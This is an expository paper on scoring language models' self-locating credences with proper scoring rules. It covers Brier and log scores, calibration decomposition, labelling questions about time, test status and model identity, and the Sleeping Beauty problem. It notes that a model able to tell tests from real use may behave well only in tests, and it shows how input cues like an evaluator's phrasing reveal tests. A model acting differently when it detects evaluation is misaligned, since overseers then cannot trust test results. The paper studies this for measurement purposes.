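# Eliciting calibrated self-locating credences from language models with proper scoring rules

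## Self-locating credences, calibration and proper scoring rules

A language model can assign probabilities to "yes" and "no" as answers to both "Did France win the 2018 World Cup?" and "Is it now 2026?" The correct answer to the first question will always be yes, because France won. The correct answer to the second depends on when someone asks it, and changes from yes in December 2026 to no a year later.

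A probability for the second kind of question is a self-locating credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1 about one's own place in the world. The probability that "this conversation is a test" is another example. Developers and evaluators want these probabilities because a model that gets the year wrong will also get ages and deadlines wrong, and a model that can tell tests from real use may behave well only in tests.

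Since the 1950s forecasters have used proper scoring rules to elicit honest probabilities. The rule sets a penalty based on the probability a forecaster states and whether the event happens, and she expects the lowest penalty when she states what she believes. The people who developed these rules had events such as rain in mind. Whether it rained in Seattle on a given date does not depend on who is asking or when, but the answer to "Is it 2026 now?" depends on when the question is asked.

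### Centred propositions

Philosophers often treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) argued that such sets cannot capture everything people believe. He imagined two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, yet neither knows which of the two he is. A more everyday case is an insomniac who knows that he lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978 but wonders, at 3:49 a.m., what time it is.

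Lewis's solution was to let beliefs pick out positions within worlds as well as whole worlds. A centred world, an idea he found in W. V. Quine, is a world with one position marked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) models it as a triple of a world, a time and an individual. A centred proposition is a set of such triples. "It is now 2026" contains every triple whose time falls in that year. "France won the 2018 World Cup" is a limiting case because, for any one world, it contains either all of that world's triples or none. For a language model, the individual is one copy working on one response, and a context is the occasion on which it does so, including its time, place and purpose.

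Another stock example is closer to the problem with models. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume, and his state of mind matches Hume's in every relevant way. Heimson is wrong, although Hume was right to believe the same thing, so a scorer has to know who holds the belief "I am Hume" to grade it. Similarly, a scorer needs to know the context to label "it is now 2026" with the 1 or 0 used to score the answer.

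Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, argue that these cases don't call for a new kind of proposition. They see them as instances of an older puzzle about one thing with two names, like Superman and Clark Kent. The dispute makes little difference to scoring, because on any of the competing theories the scorer must still record a 1 for some contexts and a 0 for others.

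### Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function that takes a report q (the probability someone states) and a label, and returns a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference, treats this number as a reward to maximise. Most later work treats it as a penalty to minimise, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes. In what follows, lower scores are better.

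Let the reporter's credence be p. Before she learns the truth, she expects a penalty of

p × (penalty for q if the label is 1) + (1 − p) × (penalty for q if the label is 0).

The rule is strictly proper if, for every p, this expectation is minimized only at q = p. If q = p always minimizes it but another report may tie, the rule is merely proper. For example, a merely proper rule might give a penalty of 1 when the report is on the opposite side of one half from the outcome, and 0 otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.8 then expects the same penalty whether she reports 0.6 or 0.99, so her report reveals only whether her credence is above or below one half.

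The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between report and label, so the penalty is (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives q² − 2pq + p, and completing the square gives

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper. This term is also the exact amount that misreporting adds to the expected penalty. With a credence of 0.8, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.16. Rounding up to 1 raises it to 0.20, and hedging down to 0.5 raises it to 0.25. A report that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.0025, so the incentive to report exactly is weak near the optimum.

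The log score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, gives a report q a penalty of −ln q if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. For a reporter with credence p, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, and this is the minimum because the curve bends upward throughout. If her credence is 0.8, reporting 0.8 has an expected penalty of about 0.50, and reporting 0.99 has one of about 0.93. Reporting 1 has an infinite expected penalty, because she gives a 20% chance to an outcome her report rules out, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

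The linear score, which uses the plain distance |label − q| instead of a square or a logarithm, is not proper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q, which is a straight line in q and so has its lowest point at one end. With p = 0.8 the line is 0.8 − 0.6q, so an honest report of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32, while a report of 1 has one of 0.20. The report that minimises the expected penalty is 1 for any credence above one half and 0 for any credence below it. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. A person who gives each colour a credence of 1/3 has a total linear penalty of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a credence of 0 has a lower total of 1, despite being certain that no ball will be drawn.

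There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Levinstein ties the choice among them to the decisions the credence will inform, using a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to proceed as if it were 2026. The loss is c for proceeding when it is not 2026, and 1 − c for failing to proceed when it is. An assistant with credence q that it is 2026 should proceed when q is above c. Now suppose c is unknown in advance and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If it is 2026, the assistant incurs a loss when c exceeds q, and the average loss over all values of c is (1 − q)²/2. If it is not 2026, the assistant incurs a loss when c is below q, and the average is q²/2. These are the two Brier penalties, halved. If each c is instead weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)), which emphasizes values near 0 and 1, the same calculation produces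 the log score. So the log score suits uses in which the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 matters a lot, and the Brier score suits uses with no such emphasis.

### Calibration and the split of the Brier score

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a reporter gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual credence, but an honest reporter can still be badly wrong. Calibration is how well reports match the facts. If a reporter is calibrated, about 70% of the cases to which it gives 0.7 turn out true. Given enough cases, an outsider can check calibration, but not honesty.

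Calibration is also easy to achieve with little knowledge. If a proposition is true in half of a collection of cases, a reporter who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) points out for the general case, but her reports don't help tell one case from another. Weather forecasters call this kind of report the climatological forecast, which is the long-run average for the date. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery say the aim of forecasting is sharpness subject to calibration, meaning that reports should be as far from 0.5 as they can be while still matching the frequencies.

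The Brier score responds to both qualities, and the algebra above already shows how. Nothing in it required p to be a credence. Take all the cases in which a reporter said q, and let f be the fraction of them that were true. The mean penalty in that group is (q − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same steps as before. Averaging the first part over all groups gives the quantity that meteorologists call reliability. (The name is backwards: zero is perfect, and higher is worse.) The second part, averaged, is the variation in the labels that remains once the reports are known. It equals the total variation minus whatever the reports account for. If b is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the proposition is true, the total is b(1 − b), and its name is uncertainty. The part that the reports account for is the average of (f − b)², and its name is resolution. Allan Murphy published the result in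 1973, and *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) reaches it by this two-step route:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

As an example, suppose someone asks a model in ten contexts whether it is now 2026. Five of the contexts are in 2026 and five are in other years. The model has some clues, perhaps a recent event that the user mentions. In five contexts the clues point towards 2026, and in four of those it is 2026. In the other five the clues point away from 2026, but in one of those it is 2026. The table compares four ways of turning the clues into credences.

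| Reports in the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The second row is easy to verify by hand. In the first group, four true cases score 0.01 each and one false case scores 0.81. In the second group, one true case scores 0.49 and four false cases score 0.09 each. Each group totals 0.85, so the mean over all ten cases is 1.70/10 = 0.17.

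The 0.5 reporter is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score in the table. The reports of 0.9 and 0.3 are much more useful despite being miscalibrated, and someone who knew the frequencies could lower their score to 0.16 by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.3 as 0.2. The 0.5 reporter's score cannot be improved this way, because relabelling can merge groups of cases but not split them. It can therefore remove a reliability penalty but not add resolution. The linear score would rank the last row first, because its mean penalty is 0.20 for reports of 1 and 0 and 0.32 for reports of 0.8 and 0.2.

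*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) proposes that a useful forecast should have a Brier score lower than the uncertainty term, since a forecaster who knows the base rate can match that term by always giving the base rate. This test needs care with self-locating questions, because the base rate depends on when and where the evaluator chose to ask. If the evaluator had run all ten conversations on one afternoon in December 2026, every label would be 1 and the uncertainty would be zero. A model that always gave a probability of 1 would get a perfect score, and the evaluator would learn nothing about whether it could tell one year from another. Comparing evaluations is also difficult, because Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. The usual correction is a "skill score", which expresses a score as an improvement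 over the base-rate forecast but is generally not proper. Murphy showed that the gain from gaming it shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### How a language model is placed

A language model produces a response from its input text, which consists of the user's words and any instructions, documents or date that the operator has placed before them. Operators run many copies of one model at the same time. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless a person or program supplies it as text. The training data end at a cutoff date, but people go on using the model for months or years afterward.

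The same input therefore gives the same probabilities over possible replies in 2026 and in 2027, although the reply itself may vary because the software usually draws at random from those probabilities. The model is in the insomniac's position, except that it cannot check a clock. Unless something in the text differs between the two years, the model's report cannot depend on the year, even though the label does.

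For any input text, the report with the lowest mean Brier score is the fraction of contexts with that text in which the proposition is true. Suppose a company offers a model from July 2026 to June 2027, and users ask it the bare question "Is it now 2026?" If traffic is steady, about half of these contexts fall in 2026 and the best report is about 0.5. If three times as many people ask in the second half of the period, the best report is 0.25, although the model and what it has read are the same in both cases. Including the date in the input removes this dependence on traffic for this question, because the answer is then the same in every context with the same input, and a model that reads the date can reach full resolution.

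### Five assumptions

Lewis asked what would happen to decision theory if beliefs were about positions instead of worlds, and answered "very little." One replaces the space of worlds with the space of centred worlds and keeps the rest of the theory. He was right for a single report in a single context, where the Brier derivation needs no change. But the expected Brier score, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², describes one reporter, one report and one label, while a model in use gives many reports from many positions. The expression rests on five assumptions, and self-locating questions give reason to doubt all of them.

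1. *The label is fixed.* The proposition has one truth value, which stays the same from the moment of the report to the moment of scoring. "It is now 2026" can change from true to false between the two. Theories of belief change run into a similar difficulty. The standard rule for learning from evidence never lowers a certainty, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it cannot describe a professor who is rightly certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon and who must give that up half an hour later.

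2. *The number of reports does not depend on the truth.* In the expression, p and 1 − p each multiply exactly one penalty. If the question comes up twice when the proposition is true and once when it is false, as in the philosophers' problem of Sleeping Beauty, adding up the penalties changes the balance between them.

3. *Every report is equally likely to count.* An evaluator may be able to establish the label in some contexts and not in others, and which contexts those are may depend on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a related result of Levinstein's: if the weight on a credence's score varies with how the world turns out, the total score is no longer strictly proper.

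4. *The report does not alter the truth.* The derivation holds p still while q varies. The same encyclopedia entry describes a mind-reader who controls whether a proposition is true and who, with one exception, makes it false whenever the believer's credence in it exceeds one half. For a model the interference can be more ordinary: an evaluator who reads "this is probably a test" may end the test.

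5. *The reporter cares only about the expected score.* Strict propriety says which report has the lowest expected penalty. It gives no reason to choose that report to someone who wants to win a contest or please a listener, and a language model has no stake in the penalty at all unless its developers have made one, for instance by using the score as a reward in training.

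## Writing a self-locating question that can be scored

"Is it now 2026?" has no truth value until someone specifies whose "now" is meant. Before asking, an evaluator has to choose the speaker, the moment at which the proposition must be true, the record that will settle it, and the collection of contexts over which the reports should be calibrated. These choices give each report a fixed label. We assume throughout that the model gives one report per event, because repeated reports change which credence minimizes the expected total penalty.

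### The speaker

A person who says "I" refers to one body with one history. A language model offers several candidates, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out:

- the model, meaning its architecture and trained weights
- a physical instance, meaning the hardware that runs it
- a virtual instance, meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation
- a thread, meaning a conversation that continues even when one model takes over from another
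- a persona, meaning the character the model adopts.

Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these, if any, is a mind. An evaluator can leave that open, but needs to pick a speaker for whom the self-locating question has a definite answer.

In ordinary use, the candidates for what "you" refers to don't correspond one to one. An operator may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Some services also switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through a conversation, so "Are you a reasoning model?" can be true of one response and false of the next. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the speaker is a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread. On that view, the same speaker has been both, so the question has a label for each response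 but no single label for the whole thread.

The safest default is therefore to treat a single response as the speaker. The whole conversation works better for "Is this conversation a test?", and the model as a whole for "Do your training data end before July 2025?" Even a single response can have several contributors. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and the copies consult other companies' models. An evaluator who questions such a group could treat the copy that writes the final text as the speaker, but has to say so.

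The word "you" does not settle what a self-locating question refers to. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) gives examples in which a chatbot's "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, as when it talks of improving through user feedback, and others in which "I" can only mean the participant in that conversation. Training can also change what the word refers to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined "I", then described an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Before the training, fewer than 1% of answers were yes. Afterward, the figure was 70% for models trained to identify with their weights, 83% for those trained to identify with their preferences, and 0% for those trained to identify with one running process,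 although all had the same facts about the other deployment. If an evaluator asks "Are you talking to anyone else right now?", two models could agree on everything in the server log and still give opposite answers.

### The moment

The sentence "Fewer than 500 words of this answer have been written" is true when a model begins a 700-word answer and false when it finishes. The evaluator can give the sentence a single truth value by judging it at the point where the model states its probability. Changing it to "This answer will have fewer than 500 words when finished" also works, but then the model can make it true by stopping early.

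Small models answer this kind of question poorly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, collected 1,000 summaries from three models, with target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They showed each model its own summaries and asked how long they were. The errors were larger for longer texts. In a second experiment, an outside program inserted the true running count at the end of each sentence. When the target was set in words, this cut one model's average deviation from the target on summaries of government reports from about 61 words to 21.

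The same counter could supply the label for the 500-word question, but the evaluator would have to hide the count from the model to test the model's own estimate. A bad estimate doesn't prove that the information is missing. *LARFT* (2026) reports that a running count of length can be read from a model's internal activations, starting in the second layer.

Clock time is harder for a model to track than text length. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model as being on standby between turns, so the same user message might arrive after ten seconds or ten days. As *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) puts it, "The model observes tokens, not elapsed time." It tested models on pairs of tasks where apparent difficulty did not reliably indicate which task took longer, and they did no better than chance at comparing the durations. For a question about the year, it rarely matters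 which exact moment counts as "now", but around midnight on 31 December the evaluator needs a rule, such as using the UTC time when the server starts the response.

### Why a log entry cannot replace "now"

Asking about "Response 4417 was produced in 2026" would avoid these problems, but it would replace the self-locating question with a different one. That sentence has the same truth value for everyone at all times, as the standard theory of scoring requires.

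Suppose a log lists 10,000 responses, and 6,000 of them, including response 4417, are from 2026. A model with the whole log in its input can assign a probability of 1 to "response 4417 is from 2026" and may still be unable to tell which response it is now producing. If every entry seems equally likely to be its own, its credence that it is now 2026 should be 0.6, and studying the log for longer will not change that. The model is in the same position as Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world except which of them they are.

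The philosopher John Perry reached the same conclusion from an experience in a supermarket, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He followed a trail of sugar around the aisles, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. Perry argued that no description could replace "I" in that belief, because he could have believed that the bearded man in the blue shirt, or even John Perry, was making a mess and still gone on chasing him.

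Another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, is even closer to the model with the log. Lingens is an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and still does not know who or where he is. Perry made the same point about time with a professor who believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*.

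Real speakers usually do have a description that they know fits only them. If Lingens thinks of himself as the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading that biography, he can learn where he is by learning where that man is. But this works only because he already believes that he is that man, which is a self-locating belief.

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, shows when such a replacement is legitimate. In his example, Olga wakes twice beside a clock that has reset itself during the night. The second time, she can replace "It is now afternoon" with "It is afternoon the second time Olga awakens", because she is certain that this is the second time. She could not do this if she had lost count. An operator can put a model in Olga's position by writing "You are producing response 4417" into its input. If the model treats this line as true, it should give the self-locating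 sentence and its replacement the same probability. Without this line or an equivalent clue, a good score on one is no evidence of a good score on the other.

A more promising wording is "This response is being produced in 2026". Philosophers call this sentence token-reflexive because it refers to the utterance that contains it. It is better for scoring than "It is now 2026" because it specifies both the speaker and the moment, but it is still self-locating. "This response" refers to a different response in each context, so the sentence is true in some contexts and false in others. A model with the complete log would still need to know which entry is "this response".

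Perry's own theory suggests how to handle such a sentence. He held that people who believe "I am the messy shopper" share a mental state, through which each believes a different ordinary proposition. In a scored question, the model can likewise always see the same words, while the evaluator looks up which response they refer to on each occasion. The number 4417 should therefore go in the evaluator's scoring sheet, where it links a report to its label.

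### The label and the population

The evaluator should write the labelling rule before collecting any reports and keep the record that settles the answer out of the model's input. If the input contains the timestamp, for example, the question tests whether the model can read a date. That may be worth testing, but it is a different skill from working out the date from indirect clues.

The question needs to define the population just as carefully. If the population is "all responses produced between July 2026 and June 2027", a conversation with twenty responses counts twenty times as much as a conversation with one. Defining it as "one response drawn at random from each conversation in that period" weights conversations equally. Long conversations may be tests more or less often than short ones, so a model could be calibrated over one of these populations but not the other.

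The table sorts self-locating questions by the kind of fact that settles them.

| Kind | Example | What settles it | When there is no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | This response is being produced in 2026 | Server clock at the start of the response | The log has no reliable timestamp |
| Situation | This conversation is a test | The sender's purpose, recorded in advance | Nobody recorded the purpose, or it was mixed |
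| Identity | The model writing this response is version X | The operator's record of which model ran | The host may have substituted another model |
| Position | This is the third response in the conversation | The full transcript or a run number | The record does not separate the copies or turns |

Questions about the model's situation, such as whether a conversation is a test, are the most open to dispute. A reasonable definition counts a conversation as a test if the sender started it to measure the model's behaviour. Evaluators can then label their own traffic with confidence. But a customer who types in an invented complaint to see how the model copes is also measuring its behaviour, and the log may not show that motive. The evaluator can label such cases 0 by restricting the definition to tests by the developer and its contractors. Otherwise the evaluator has to leave them unlabelled.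 The text of a conversation cannot determine its label, because an evaluator can copy a real conversation, which has the label 0, and send it again as a test, which has the label 1.

A program can answer a question about position by counting turns, but the answer can depend on which record it counts. If an operator deletes early messages to save space, the third response in the full record may be the first one in the text that the model reads. That text may also misidentify who wrote a message. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) points out that only a header giving the sender's role distinguishes the model's own messages from everyone else's. If someone edits the header, a user's words appear as the model's. The label for "I wrote the previous message" should therefore come from the server's record of what the model generated.

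Models also have trouble judging the length of their input. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested three models on estimating the number of tokens in their input. For longer inputs, they tended to repeat a few values, such as 6,200 or 9,800. An exact count is easy to get from the tokenizer.

Suppose an operator runs two copies of a model on the same text, and the evaluator tosses a coin to decide which one to ask "Are you copy A?" The run number shows whether the correct answer is yes or no, and the best probability to report is 0.5 because nothing in the text distinguishes the copies. "Is the computer producing this response in Texas?" has no correct answer to score against if machines in several states share the work. "Is the other copy also you?" can't be scored from a log either, because the answer depends on what "you" means.

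### Which model is speaking

Identity questions have clearer labels, and researchers have tested them most directly. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) gave the exact model, and all 20 came from Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Another 56% were correct but incomplete, usually naming only the company or model family, and 36% were wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" and Claude-Sonnet-5 answered "GPT-5" all ten times, so asking again would not have exposed either mistake.

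The result depends heavily on how specific the question is. By the same counts, 187 of the 250 answers, about 75%, identified the right company, so a model will seem to know itself much better if an evaluator asks "Are you a Qwen model?" than if the evaluator asks for the version. The errors show that an evaluator cannot use a model's own answer as the label. Whether the models are calibrated can't be determined from these answers, because they are names rather than probabilities.

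Part of the explanation is that some models get their identity from the input. Chat websites often put a line such as "You are ChatGPT" before the user's message, but developers who use the API may not. When Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked "Which version of Claude are you?" through the API, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both accepted the identity implied by the question and answered that they were Claude 2.0.

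Lehr and colleagues found a similar effect without a leading question, using a word-association task in which GPT-4o matched the names GPT and Gemini to words such as "me" and "they". It matched GPT with itself on 98% of items after a line identifying it as ChatGPT, but on only 6% after a line identifying it as Gemini. The correct label was GPT-4o in both cases, so an evaluator should state whether the population includes inputs with false identities.

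Disguising the question can also change the result. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid identity questions in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks. The 16 models plainly claimed a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model.

A related question is whether a model can recognise text that it wrote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier results, in which one group found some ability, another found none, and a third found that it varied by model. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, and then asked each model which of the ten had written a given text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, nearly 98% of the guesses went to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the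 texts. In one case, GPT-5 got the date wrong and so made a mistake about identity, ruling itself out because GPT-5 "isn't released yet".

The same experiment shows why accuracy alone is a bad measure for these questions. When Bai and colleagues asked "Did you write this?", a model could be right 90% of the time by always answering no. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500.

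The evaluator's own label may also be wrong, if a hosting company runs a different model from the one requested. *Forty Questions* (2026) checks a model's identity by comparing its one-word answers with stored profiles, which can be more reliable than asking the model what it is. In a blind trial on ten models from a second host, this method identified all ten using the full set of more than 90 questions, and eight using the best twenty. Some of the stored answers may have come from the same host, which would make the trial easier. The method also identified models 91% to 94% of the time when they had been given other instructions, including a made-up persona.

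### One input in 200 contexts

Even with a good question and correct labels, the input limits how well any model can do. Suppose exactly the same text reaches a model in 200 contexts, and the model has to give a probability that the conversation is a test. Evaluators sent the text in 40 of the contexts and customers sent it in the other 160. If the model reports q every time, its mean Brier score is

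[40(1 − q)² + 160q²] / 200 = 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q² = (q − 0.2)² + 0.16.

The best single report is therefore 0.2, which scores 0.16. A report of 0 scores 0.20, a report of 0.5 scores 0.25 and a report of 1 scores 0.80.

A constant report of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated over these contexts, but it doesn't distinguish the 40 tests from the rest. Someone with the server log could report 1 for the tests and 0 for the rest, and get a perfect score of 0. The model can't do this however well it reasons, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two groups.

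Varying the reports doesn't help either. Suppose random sampling makes the model report 0.1 in half of the contexts and 0.3 in the other half, and tests make up 20% of each half. The average report is still 0.2, but each report is off by 0.1, so the mean score rises from 0.16 to 0.17.

A model can score better when the input contains more information. Suppose 40 of the 200 inputs also contain an odd phrase that evaluators tend to use, and 32 of those 40 are tests, compared with 8 of the other 160. The best reports are now 0.8 with the phrase and 0.05 without it, and the mean score falls to 0.07. A model that ignores the phrase and keeps reporting 0.2 is still calibrated over all 200 inputs, but it scores 0.16. It loses 0.09 by ignoring the phrase, and no model with these inputs could eliminate the remaining 0.07.

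The figure of 0.2 holds only for this population. If tests made up 60% of the contexts with the original text, a report of 0.2 would score 0.40. An evaluator who knows both shares can correct for the change. If the 200 contexts are a random sample from a larger population, the figure is also only an estimate, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.055 either way, so the evaluator could not fault a model for reporting 0.17 or 0.23.

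## Adding up scores when the same report is given more than once

In the 200-context example, each context contributed one report. Evaluators also send the same prompt several times, for instance to see how much the answers vary. If they send it five times regardless of the truth, every penalty counts five times and the best report stays the same. If the number of times depends on the truth, the usual expected Brier score no longer applies. The evaluator then has to choose how to combine the penalties, and the best report depends on that choice.

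### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The standard example comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a fair coin to decide how often to wake her. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but she can't tell which day it is when she wakes. What should her credence then be that the coin landed heads?

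Elga lists three situations Beauty could be in when she wakes: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. He gives a quick argument for each of two answers. The first is that her credence in heads should still be 1/2, because the coin is fair and she learns nothing she did not expect. The second is that it should be 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga defended 1/3 and Lewis defended 1/2. The dispute continues, and *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) offers a new argument against Lewis's side and counts most published positions as favouring 1/3.

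"The coin landed heads" is not self-locating, so labelling Beauty's reports is easy. The difficulty is that she gives one report if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails.

### The same penalties, summed and averaged

Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, worked out which credence is best under the Brier score. Let q be the probability of heads that Beauty reports each time she wakes. On heads, she incurs a single penalty of (1 − q)². On tails, she incurs a penalty of q² on both Monday and Tuesday.

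Summed scoring adds the two tails penalties, so the expected score is

½(1 − q)² + ½(q² + q²) = (3/2)(q − 1/3)² + 1/3.

Averaged scoring takes their mean, so the expected score is

½(1 − q)² + ½ × (q² + q²)/2 = (q − 1/2)² + 1/4.

The squared terms show that the first expression is lowest at 1/3 and the second at 1/2. The table gives the figures for both reports.

| Report for heads | Penalty on heads | Penalty at each tails waking | Expected sum | Expected average |
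|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. The expected sums are higher simply because they contain more penalties.

Reporting twice does not by itself cause the disagreement. Kierland and Monton also describe a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time, about which Alice gives her opinion twice however it lands. If she reports 1/2 both times, her expected sum is 1/2 and her expected average is 1/4. Reporting 2/3 lowers them to 4/9 and 2/9, and no other report does better on either measure.

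The drug matters too, because it makes Beauty give the same report on both days. If she could tell the days apart, she could minimize her expected sum by reporting 1/2 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, since she is awake on Tuesday only after tails. This would lower her expected sum from 1/3 to 1/4.

### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any strictly proper scoring rule and any number of possible outcomes. Number the possible courses of events 1, 2, 3 and so on. For course i, let

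- pᵢ be its probability
- nᵢ be the number of reports the reporter gives in it
- fᵢ be the fraction of those reports for which the proposition is true
- wᵢ be the weight that the evaluator gives to the average penalty in it.

Write S₁(q) for the penalty for a report of q when the label is 1, and S₀(q) for the penalty when it is 0. If the reporter gives the same q every time, the expected score is

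Σ pᵢwᵢ [fᵢ S₁(q) + (1 − fᵢ) S₀(q)].

Dividing by Σ pᵢwᵢ does not change which q is best, because the report does not affect that quantity. The result is

r S₁(q) + (1 − r) S₀(q), where r = Σ pᵢwᵢfᵢ / Σ pᵢwᵢ.

This is the expected penalty for someone who has a credence of r and gives a single report. Strict propriety means that it is lowest only at q = r, so the best common report is r, the weighted share of cases in which the proposition is true.

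The sum of nᵢ penalties is nᵢ times their average, so summed scoring sets the weight wᵢ to nᵢ, while averaged scoring sets it to 1. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty reports her credence in heads once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and fᵢ is 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The report that minimizes her expected penalty is (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 2) = 1/3 under summed scoring and ½/(½ + ½) = 1/2 under averaged scoring.

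*Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* (De Bona, 2025) proves these two results for every strictly proper rule. For example, the log score has an expected sum of about 0.95 for a report of 1/3 and 1.04 for a report of 1/2. The expected averages are about 0.75 and 0.69, so the order reverses, as it does with the Brier score. Switching to another strictly proper rule therefore can't settle which report is better.

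Other weights are possible. De Bona mentions treating the Monday and Tuesday penalties as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and scoring Beauty by the length of the hypotenuse. Two equal penalties then count as √2 times one penalty, and the best report for heads is 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41. An evaluator could make any number strictly between 0 and 1 the best report by changing the weights, without altering the scoring rule.

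The formula also shows how far apart summing and averaging will be:

best summed report − best averaged report = covariance of nᵢ and fᵢ / expected number of reports.

The covariance is the expected product of the two quantities minus the product of their expectations. In Beauty's case, the expected number of reports is 3/2 and the expected value of fᵢ is 1/2. The number of reports times fᵢ is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected value is 1/2. The covariance is therefore 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, and dividing by 3/2 gives −1/6, which equals 1/3 − 1/2. For Alice, nᵢ is always 2, so the covariance is zero and the two methods agree.

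Repeating a report can change which report scores best even when there is no uncertainty about time or identity. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, imagines someone with a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit of π is 7. A stranger offers to bet her a dollar at even odds that it is, so she wins if it isn't. She must make the same bet a hundred times if the digit is 7 and only once otherwise. The expected result of accepting is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $100, a loss of $9.10. Bostrom argues that she can decline the bet and keep her credence of 1/10. Suppose she instead has to report a probability that the digit is 7, giving the same number a hundred times if it is and once if it isn't. Her best report is (0.1 × 100)/(0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.92, if the scores are summed, and 0.1 if they are averaged.

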